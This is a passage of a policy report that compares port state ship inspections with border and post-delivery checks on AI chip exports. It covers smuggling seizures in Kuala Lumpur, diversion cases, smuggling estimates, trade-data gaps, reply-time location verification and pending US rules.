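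China carried out 28% of the region's inspections and made 55% of its detentions. Without China, the regional detention rate would be 2.2% instead of 3.5%. The rate could therefore rise simply because a strict country inspected more ships.

European countries differ as well, although EU law binds most of them to the same procedures. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) analysed 32,206 inspections by 25 European countries in 2014 and 2015. The share that found a defect ranged from 20% in one country to 69% in another. Some of this variation reflects differences in the ships that call at each country's ports, so the researchers adjusted for the type of inspection and for each ship's type, age and flag. In five countries, the chance of finding a defect was still more than 40 percentage points lower than in the strictest one.

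The country of inspection alone explained only about 6.5% of the variation in whether officers found any defect, and adding details of the ship and the inspection raised this to 22%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, so officers' judgement and luck may have mattered a good deal. The European Commission supplied the data on condition that the countries stayed anonymous, so shipowners and the public cannot learn from the study which ones are lax.

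Graziano and colleagues also had information on the 845 officers. Their professional background made little difference, but the size of the team mattered a great deal:

| Officers on board | Share of inspections | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 56.8% | 1.7% |
| Two | 36.9% | 4.3% |
| Three or more | 6.3% | 13.8% |

A team of three or more was 14 percentage points more likely to detain a ship than a single officer, even after adjusting for the ship, the country and the type of inspection. Three people can inspect the bridge, the engine room and the lifeboats more thoroughly in the same time. But the difference may also arise because authorities send more officers to ships they already suspect.

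If team size caused the whole difference, larger teams alone could explain a rising detention rate. Suppose the share of inspections with one officer fell to 40%, while the share with two rose to 50% and with three or more to 10%. The overall rate would rise from 3.4% to 4.2% with no change in the ships.

Chip checks should rely as little as possible on an officer's impression. Reading a serial number gives the same answer in Dubai and Singapore. Governments could also send identical test consignments through several airports to see which officers notice a false declaration.

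### Bribery

Corruption is hard to detect from inspection statistics. An officer who takes money to ignore a defect writes a clean report, and one who invents a defect to extort money may drop it before writing anything. A very low detention rate could result from good ships, hurried officers or bribery, so the rate alone is not enough to accuse a country of corruption. The Maritime Anti-Corruption Network, a group of shipping companies, collects anonymous reports of demands for bribes, but these are a more reliable guide to where captains complain than to how often officers take money.

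The regimes rely mostly on training and codes of conduct, which the Tokyo and Indian Ocean members discussed at a joint seminar in 2025. Shared databases also help, because an officer who ignores an obvious fault risks being found out at the ship's next port.

Unlike a ship, which can be inspected again at its next port, a smuggled server may never go through another border check. Border officers who check chips should therefore work in pairs, and their scanners should send serial numbers directly to a second agency before anyone releases the goods.

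### Changes of flag, false flags and bad certificates

An owner can lower a ship's risk score by changing its flag. The 15-year-old bulk carrier that scored five points in the earlier example would drop to three under a White List flag, and officers would then inspect it about half as often, without any repairs having been made. Mejia and colleagues note that owners may also change classification societies to avoid controls. The ship keeps its own inspection record after either change.

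Chip buyers can easily switch to a new company, so customs officers should treat a change of consignee partway through an order as a reason to inspect the goods.

Some ships fly flags that no government has granted. The Tokyo MOU reports that in 2025 its officers carried out 32 inspections of ships claiming the flag of Sint Maarten. This Caribbean territory has no international register, according to an IMO circular of May 2025. Officers also carried out six inspections of ships under a fraudulent flag of Aruba and five under one of Malawi. These ships have no flag State that can answer for their condition. The Tokyo MOU no longer counts the inspections in the flags' records, since the governments had nothing to do with the ships. Its members agreed in October 2025 to consider joint measures, and the Paris MoU lists false flags and fraudulent certificates among the problems that need global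 cooperation.

A forger who can invent a shipping register can also invent an export licence and a website that confirms it. An officer who doubts a chip licence should contact the issuing agency using contact details that governments have exchanged in advance, never a telephone number or link printed on the document.

Genuine certificates can also be worthless if the issuer is careless. The Paris MoU counts detentions for which the classification society shares responsibility. From 2023 to 2025, DNV, a large Norwegian-based society, had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections, or 0.14%. The small societies that the Paris MoU groups as "other" had 35 in 342, or about 10%. The Paris MoU also sees a measurable decline in the quality of certain societies.

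Tokyo MOU members have a related problem with classification societies and flag States that extend certificates beyond the limits in the conventions. BIS could guard against the equivalent problem with chips by retesting some certified batches and publishing each laboratory's results, so that careless laboratories lose business.

### Ships that never call

Port inspection does not reach most of the shadow fleet. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping at a port, which endangers crews, other ships and the coast. Gabon's flag is associated with that fleet, and ships flying it had only two inspections in the Paris region in 2025.

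Avoidance also distorts the statistics. Ships under the flags of Cameroon, Comoros and Tanzania accounted for 209 Paris inspections and 57 detentions in 2025. If all of them stopped calling at Paris ports but kept sailing past the coast, the region's detention rate would fall from 4.2% to 3.9%, but the coast would be no safer.

Smugglers can also change route or carry a few chips in hand luggage. A fall in seizures at one airport should therefore count as success only if other evidence supports that conclusion, such as a rising black-market price for servers or fewer controlled chips found in data centres barred from having them.

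## What border checks on AI chips have caught and missed

Border officers have caught some smuggled AI chips, most visibly at Kuala Lumpur International Airport, where two seizures in 2026 were together worth about $25 million. Investigators, auditors and reporters have traced alleged diversions worth billions of dollars, in which the chips had already crossed several borders without anyone stopping them.

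### Two seizures in Kuala Lumpur

On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspecting the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur airport opened a consignment of "computer components" and found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. The servers had come by air and were due to continue to another Asian country. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), the shipment's papers listed Malaysia as a transit destination, and sending the servers on would have required a permit under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act. Customs valued the servers at 52.9 million ringgit, about $13 million.

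On 15 October, officers in the same zone found another 30 servers, this time labelled "electronic components". They were worth about $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips* (2026). These too were being shipped from one Asian country to another without a permit. In both cases, customs called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment.

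The average value per server was about $180,000 in June and $400,000 in October, which suggests the October servers held newer chips or more of them. According to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026), customs did not name the chipmaker or the destination country in the June case. Customs withheld the route in October as well, citing the continuing investigation.

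The airport's customs director linked at least five cases, worth more than 100 million ringgit in total, to the same network (AsiaOne, *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*, 2026). The June and October seizures alone add up to 102.4 million ringgit, so the other three were probably small.

If customs are right about the link, the network lost $13 million of servers in June and tried again four months later. High resale prices could explain why. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China, puts black-market prices at up to about twice the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who sells at twice cost can lose half of all shipments and still break even. At three times cost, roughly the price of H200 servers in mainland China in late October, the smuggler could lose two-thirds. Fines and prison sentences would lower these limits,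 so arrests may deter smugglers more than seizures do.

### The rule behind the seizures

Until mid-2025, Malaysia did not list Nvidia servers as controlled items under its Strategic Trade Act (The Diplomat, *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem*, 2025). A false customs declaration was already an offence, but a trader who accurately declared AI servers bound for China would not normally have broken Malaysian export controls.

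In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, transit and transshipment (transfer from one aircraft or ship to another) of high-performance AI chips of American origin. It based the requirement on the Strategic Trade Act's "catch-all" clause, which covers goods that are not on the official control list.

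Because the rule covers transit, it applies in the free trade zone. It also gives customs officers an offence to enforce under their own law, so they no longer depend on an American licence requirement. A smuggler now has to apply for a permit or hide what is in the crate, and officers can disprove a false description by opening the crate. American prosecutors similarly use ships' false oil record books as evidence.

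Malaysia's rule covers only chips leaving the country. Teoh (2026) notes in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users. The government therefore has no ready list of the chips that should be in the country.

In November 2026, Malaysia responded to allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with a Malaysian subsidiary. On 10 November the trade minister said that the subsidiary was not under investigation, because Malaysia had neither credible evidence nor a formal request from a foreign authority. Three days later his ministry said that it was checking with customs whether any of the imported chips had left the country. Singapore had meanwhile complained of receiving "limited information or assistance" from the United States in its own investigation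 of Megaspeed. Port inspectors in the Paris MoU region do not need formal requests to get information from each other, because they share a database.

American exporters normally needed no licence to send AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. On 16 November, BIS issued licensing requirements for shipments to those countries, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. An officer in Kuala Lumpur could then ask to see an American licence when chips arrive and a Malaysian permit when they leave, although Malaysian law does not yet require the American licence.

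### Chinese customs checks

China has also used its customs service against Nvidia chips, for different reasons. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that customs had sent teams to major Chinese ports to check semiconductor shipments. The teams first looked for chips Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, such as the H20, which Beijing was discouraging companies from buying. The checks then widened to all advanced chips, including those smuggled in against American rules.

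For a time, the US and Chinese governments were both trying to stop some of the same shipments. This was unlikely to last, because Beijing was protecting its own chipmakers and could relax the checks whenever Chinese companies ran short of computing power. Its policy did change quickly, and it later approved H200 imports case by case. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so a Chinese officer who finds a smuggled server cannot treat the breach of US export controls as an offence.

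The newspaper gave no count of seizures. If the checks reduced smuggling, black-market prices should have changed, but H20 restrictions, new American licences and shortages were also affecting those prices.

### Cases that investigators found

Most of the large cases were discovered away from any border. The table lists the main ones. Its figures are allegations or estimates, except those for the Malaysian seizures.

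| Case | Scale | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, June 2026 | 72 servers, about $13 million | Customs inspection |
| Kuala Lumpur, October 2026 | 30 servers, about $12 million | Customs inspection |
| Singapore, February 2025 | About 15,600 chips, $390 million | Anonymous tip and police inquiry |
| Supermicro, March 2026 | About 80,000 chips, $2.5 billion | American criminal investigation |
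| Megaspeed, late 2025 | About 50,000 chips missing from an audit | Nvidia's audit and press reports |

In the Singapore case, police arrested three men over servers that went on to Malaysia, according to Pacific Forum. Prosecutors charged them with fraud, alleging that they deceived the suppliers about who would receive the servers. The fraud charge allowed Singapore to act without directly enforcing American export controls. One of the men, the chief executive of the cloud company Aperia, has pleaded not guilty. In November 2026, Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

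In the largest prosecution, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two colleagues in March 2026 with conspiring to break export controls. They allege that the three sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a route through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, with false documents and equipment staged to satisfy auditors.

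The indictment states that $510 million of the servers reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that most of the rest followed, because the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many. The two Kuala Lumpur seizures equal 1% of the full amount and 5% of the $510 million. These percentages give a sense of the scale, but they are not interception rates, since the seizures happened a year later at a single airport.

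Each crate in such a scheme could have passed an honest check on its way out of the United States or Taiwan, because the declared destination was a permitted one. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that a Bangkok firm received about $2.5 billion of the servers. About 80,000 chips would fill 10,000 eight-chip servers, which draw some 100 megawatts before cooling, and all the data centres in Thailand have only a few hundred megawatts between them. An officer who looked at one consignment could not have seen that the total was suspiciously large, but an agency that added up a year's deliveries to one buyer could have. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the charges became public.

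The facts about Megaspeed are still in dispute. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the American government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but two of the eight data-centre operators it said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Malaysia had recorded the serial numbers of chips entering and leaving the country, that would have narrowed the dispute, because any chip recorded entering but not leaving should still be there.

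Smaller cases were similar. In August 2025, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with shipping tens of millions of dollars of chips from California through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore. That December, the Justice Department said it had seized more than $50 million of Nvidia equipment and cash from a network that included Hao Global, a Texas company. According to a plea deal in the case, 1,776 H100s reached China. The seizure was worth about twice as much as the two in Kuala Lumpur, and it came from a criminal investigation.

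Some chips are found only after they reach their destination. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said at a press conference around 1 December 2026 that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was one it had shipped to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026).

### Estimating what got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI measures by operations on 8-bit numbers. One of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The 660,000 figure would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's.

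The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, by counting diversions from the legitimate supply chain and by counting sales to buyers in China. The two totals should be similar because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps. For each estimate they used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain number, works out the total, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results.

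The researchers listed the public allegations of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025, which come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of that. The researchers lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. Their middle estimate was 530,000.

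**Resale.** The researchers multiplied the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sells, following an earlier study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If 75 dealers each sold 1,500 chips a year, both near the middle of the 2024 ranges, they would sell 112,500 chips. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the trade, which would bring the total to about 137,000 chips a year. After allowing for newer chips and a larger market in 2025, the middle result for 2024 and 2025 combined was 700,000 H100-equivalents.

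The final estimate averages random draws from the two models, with more weight on the diversion model. Averaging narrows the interval, which is reasonable if the models' errors are unrelated. The errors may be related, because both models use some of the same cases and newspaper investigations. The CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 is close to Epoch AI's 169,000, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI took much of its method from CNAS.

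The biggest source of uncertainty is the share of smuggling that anyone has detected. Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, with a middle value of about 25%, while a technical note gives 10% to 60%. To see the effect, suppose that the known cases put 130,000 H100-equivalents in China, which is roughly what the middle results imply. The total would then be:

| Share detected | Total smuggled |
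|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 |

Going from 10% to 80% divides the total by eight, while Epoch AI's adjustment for false or exaggerated reports, which assumes 61% to 94% are accurate, changes it by a factor of only about 1.5. The mismatch between the main text and the note affects only the low end of the range.

Nobody has measured what share of smuggled chips is detected. Epoch AI based its middle estimate partly on tax evasion, of which about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, at 33%. It considers these closer matches than drug smuggling because catching a company usually exposes its earlier deals too. That is plausible for large firms with accounts and emails, but less so for a dealer who moves a few dozen chips and closes the company.

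Detection in this sense covers much more than stopping a crate at an airport. It includes a journalist learning of a shipment two years later. The list of cases leaves out attempts known to have failed, so seizures like those in Kuala Lumpur would not count towards the total. If each of the 102 servers held eight B200s, they contained about 2,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.3% of Epoch AI's middle estimate.

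Evidence since April is mixed. If Nvidia's later statement about Megaspeed is correct, much of one of the two largest allegations is wrong, though Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of those chips reached China. But Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to two people who know her. Epoch AI may have already counted some of these chips.

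These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice that has generally been legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Border checks cannot prevent the renting, because the chips never enter China.

### Trade figures that do not match

Economists use the term mirror statistics for the comparison described earlier, between what one country records as exports and what another records as imports.

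Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of about $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips at the average price in the Supermicro case.

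Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. The importer in China has broken no Chinese law by bringing in a controlled server and can declare it accurately, while the sender has good reason to keep "AI servers to China" out of the Malaysian records. As in the earlier example of servers sent from Taiwan to Malaysia, free trade zones and tariff codes can also create innocent gaps, while timing matters little over two years. Two other differences in record-keeping could contribute:

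- **Freight and insurance.** Import values normally include these and export values do not. For a $300,000 server that weighs 130 kilograms, air freight might add $1,000, far too little to matter here.
- **Origin and destination.** China records imports by the country where the goods were made. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a Hong Kong distributor who sends it to Shenzhen, China counts an import from Malaysia and Malaysia counts an export to Hong Kong. This could explain a large part of the gap.

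Counting Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore as well would show how much of the gap comes from sales through distributors there. If the combined exports still fell far short of China's figure, smuggling would become the more likely cause. Adding the $3.2 billion to the Supermicro total could count some servers twice, because some of the Supermicro servers allegedly travelled through Malaysia.

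Rising trade alone is much weaker evidence of smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia grew from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025. Malaysia was rapidly building data centres over those two years, and these needed servers.

Mirror statistics could also help to show whether the permit rule of July 2025 worked. If it stopped smuggling through Malaysia, China's recorded server imports from there should have fallen towards Malaysia's export figure. If smugglers only changed routes, the gap between the two figures would shrink for Malaysia and open up for another country, such as Thailand or Indonesia. Monthly figures would show this best, though China's own restrictions on Nvidia chips began at about the same time and would also have reduced imports.

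Records of individual shipments are more useful than national totals. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, or about $270,000 each, so a typical shipment was roughly one server. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so customs officers could have found these shipments with a keyword search before the goods left, given a reason to look and a law to apply.

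Malaysian officers now have both, but a keyword search would not have found the servers they seized in 2026, because the senders had described them as "computer components" and "electronic components". Those descriptions also fit thousands of legitimate shipments passing through the airport.

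## Checks after chips have crossed the border

Ships return to port for decades, so a later inspection can find a fault that an earlier one missed. If each inspection has a 60% chance of finding a particular fault, the chance that it has been found is 84% after two inspections and 94% after three, which a standard-risk ship in the Paris MoU region would reach in about three years. A server full of AI chips may cross one border and then run in the same rack for years, so it usually gets only one check.

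A border check can also come too early to catch illegal resale. An officer could match every serial number to a genuine licence and still pass a crate that the buyer plans to resell a month later. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as saying that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

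### What one check cannot see

| Later event or gap | Why a border check misses it | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | The named buyer may be genuine on the day | A register of owners, or a visit to the data centre |
| Size of the cluster | The operator connects the servers after they arrive | Total deliveries to one buyer; the site's electricity use |
| Models trained | The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions | Usage logs and the developer's own records |
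| Remote customers | They send their work over the internet | The data centre's contracts and customer records |
| Chips already installed | They arrived before the check existed | Owners' declarations, followed by audits |
| Chips made at home | They never reach a foreign customs post | Estimates of factory output |

Chips already installed are a problem even when the rules on new exports are clear. On 31 May 2026 BIS said that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence to obtain advanced chips, wherever the chips were going. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), the requirement dated from November 2023, but BIS had created doubt about it in May 2025 by announcing that it would not enforce a different set of chip rules. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knew how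 many chips had been shipped in the intervening year, and that the guidance did not tell data centres to stop using or servicing them.

MARPOL set dates after which old single-hull tankers could no longer carry oil. Port officers could enforce those dates because the tankers kept coming back to port. BIS could set a similar date for installed chips, but enforcing it would require someone to visit the data centre.

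### Renting chips across a border

In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives holding data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train the model there and take it home.

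No chips entered China, and export controls did not cover the data, so customs officers in both countries could have opened every suitcase without finding an offence. The company had earlier rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. At the data centre's request, it then set up a Malaysian company with local directors, so its own name need not have appeared on the contract either.

BIS closed part of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round restrictions on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sellers need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered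 in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule does not regulate renting directly.

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, which is roughly 760 H100s (95 eight-chip servers) or about 300 B200s. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, their combined TPP would be 38 million, more than three times the limit.

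A Chinese company could still do useful work below the limit. At 35% of full speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is twice the threshold at which the 2023 certification proposal would have required a training licence, but a fifth of 10²⁵, and by 2025 many leading models had taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

The rule has three features that a border check lacks:

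- **It adds up linked sites.** An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a customer's work among several data centres that it has networked to run as a unit.
- **It covers later changes of use.** If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, that change can itself require a licence, even if the operator was not a party to the original export.
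- **It reaches some existing services.** Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

Even so, no officer routinely visits the data centre, and the rule depends heavily on what sellers and operators know about their customers. An operator can look up a customer's parent company, but may not discover that a local firm with local directors is renting on behalf of someone in China. The customer-screening conditions in the January rule have the same weakness.

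It also appears that a company could get round the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of several operators whose data centres are not linked. Those chips could not easily train one large model together, but they could train several smaller ones or run finished models for customers. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and how sites are added up to be important subjects for public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

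### Timing a reply

Signal-based location verification can show roughly where a chip is after delivery. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so:

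maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip's signed reply reaches the server 1 millisecond after the server sends its request, the chip is at most about 150 km away. The true distance will be shorter, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum, cables do not run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Accounting only for the slower speed in fibre lowers the limit to about 100 km.

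An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer. Suppose a trusted server is in Singapore and the chip is licensed for a data centre nearby. A reply from the south coast of Hainan, in China, roughly 2,000 km away, would take at least 13 milliseconds. Each request includes a random number, so an accomplice in Singapore cannot send answers prepared in advance. To fake a quick reply, a smuggler would have to copy the chip's secret key or take control of its software.

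*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that checking a chip's location by its reply time is less precise than satellite positioning (GPS) but harder to fake. GPS is easier to fake because someone else can imitate its signals, while the reply-time check relies on the speed of light and a cryptographic key. IAPS also judges that a software-only version of the check would be feasible and relatively cheap.

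Location verification is usually precise enough to tell countries apart. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying work by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives an accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is too coarse to distinguish two data centres in the same city, and sometimes too coarse to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait.

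A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. The rented servers in Malaysia would have passed every check. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, makes this objection with the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but that argument is weaker because a regulator needs only an occasional reply from each chip.

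Chips that do not report are a harder problem. Suppose that 1 million exported chips must report each month, that 1% of them fail to do so for innocent reasons such as repairs or network faults, and that smugglers hold another 5,000 that never report. Officials would see about 15,000 silent chips, a third of them smuggled. They could narrow the search by looking for whole clusters that went silent together, since breakdowns are usually scattered. Some legitimate customers keep their machines off the internet for security, and those machines would need another kind of check.

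American authorities have also used simpler trackers, secretly putting location devices in some shipments they thought likely to go to China, according to a Reuters report cited in *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025). These devices can show a crate's route after it clears customs, but only until someone finds the device or unpacks the servers.

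### Nvidia's own tracking

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), and customers can use its results in BIS audits, according to Voltgrid News.

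Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, imported by itself. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so it leaves out the H100s and H200s that smugglers have already moved in large numbers.

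The announcement came three days before a Senate hearing at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions about chip diversion, so Nvidia had a political reason to appear strict. A supplier's requirement can still work quickly, because a cloud company that wants the next generation of chips has to keep its supplier satisfied, but a front company planning a single large purchase has much less to lose.

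### CSET's assessment

The most detailed comparison of methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It covers five: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation, which includes GPS and reply-time checks. They judged each method on whether its results can be verified, how accurate it is, how well it resists tampering and whether inspectors can repeat it.

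Only physical inspections and reply-time checks met all four criteria. Interviewed by Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise explains that the other methods fall short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

The researchers compared the two methods that passed, physical inspections and reply-time checks, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than reply-time checks. Reply-time checks also become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, because inspectors have to travel to each new site while a server can send one more signal for almost nothing. The result is strong evidence about cost if the simulated smugglers behave like real ones. Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling the checks would deter "unknowable".

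CSET concludes that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that it would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. CSET also stresses that the method has serious shortcomings, which policymakers have paid too little attention to. It recommends starting with reply-time checks and using physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

They would let companies choose their own method during a trial period, after which BIS could impose the best one. They also want a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales. That could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each of them could otherwise assume that another was keeping track. Ships already have a similar arrangement, with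 a flag State responsible for each one. CSET prefers that an operator certified by BIS run the servers that send the signals and receive the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest.

### Visits to the data centre

An on-site audit is the check most like a port inspection, because someone goes to the machine and compares it with its papers. The auditor could draw serial numbers at random from a list of deliveries and ask the operator to show those chips. As with the laboratory tests, checking 60 would usually be enough to reveal a 5% loss, and a larger loss would take fewer. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, as Nvidia's first audit suggested, checking ten at random would have revealed the problem about 99% of the time.

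Gaining access to a data centre is harder than counting the chips inside. A ship comes within reach of the port State's officers when it enters port, but a data centre stays where it is, and American officials normally need the host country's agreement to inspect one. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

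Sellers can partly get round this by writing a right of access into the sales contract, as a port can attach conditions to entry. A customer who refused an auditor would breach the contract, and the seller could stop deliveries. Nvidia says it will continue to check chips at customers' sites, and *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) also describes physical inspections. The auditors would still be working for the seller, so BIS would need to repeat some of their visits itself.

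Auditors also have to check all of a customer's sites at about the same time, or record serial numbers at each one. Otherwise the operator could move the same servers from one building to the next ahead of the auditors.

### Repairs, resale and updates

Some events after a chip is imported could play the role of port calls, because they require the owner to deal with someone else. No government requires a location check at any of these events, so the examples below are illustrative.

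**Repair.** The maker could refuse to repair a chip until it had checked the serial number against the register. If 5% of the chips in a cluster of 1,024 failed each year, about 50 would need repair, and sending even a few back to the maker would be enough to reveal a diverted cluster. However, Reuters reported in July 2025 that around a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing banned Nvidia chips. Checks at official repair centres would therefore mostly catch owners who did not know their chips had been smuggled.

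**Resale.** The law could require sellers to record every change of owner in a register, where buyers could look up a chip's serial number before paying. Honest buyers would want to check, because a chip without a clean history might lose its warranty and software support. Dealers who knowingly sell smuggled chips would not use the register, so its main benefit would be to separate the legal second-hand market from the illegal one.

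The maker could supply firmware updates, including security fixes, only to chips that had signed a request and passed a location check. The owner of a diverted chip could keep the old firmware, but this would become more awkward as newer AI software stopped supporting it. The pressure to update would build over months or years, and by then the chip might have finished an important training run.

A stricter version would stop a chip from working unless it regularly received permission. Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and a check of that licence before a chip could connect. This approach would come closest to detaining a ship, because the owner could not ignore the decision. It would also let the licensing government switch off machines in other countries, so many foreign buyers would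 hesitate to depend on such chips. A stolen signing key or a faulty server could also stop the chips of operators who follow the rules.

### The Chip Security Act

American legislation could soon make some of these checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the bill would require "chip security mechanisms" before export and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

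The Chip Security Act would allow security mechanisms that are not built into the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. The options include on-site audits and reply-time checks. The Commerce Department would decide which to require, so the Act's effect depends heavily on that choice.

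The March version gives the government more time than the original bill did:

| Step | Version of May 2025 | Version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism required on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms judged suitable | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, up to 2 years after the study |

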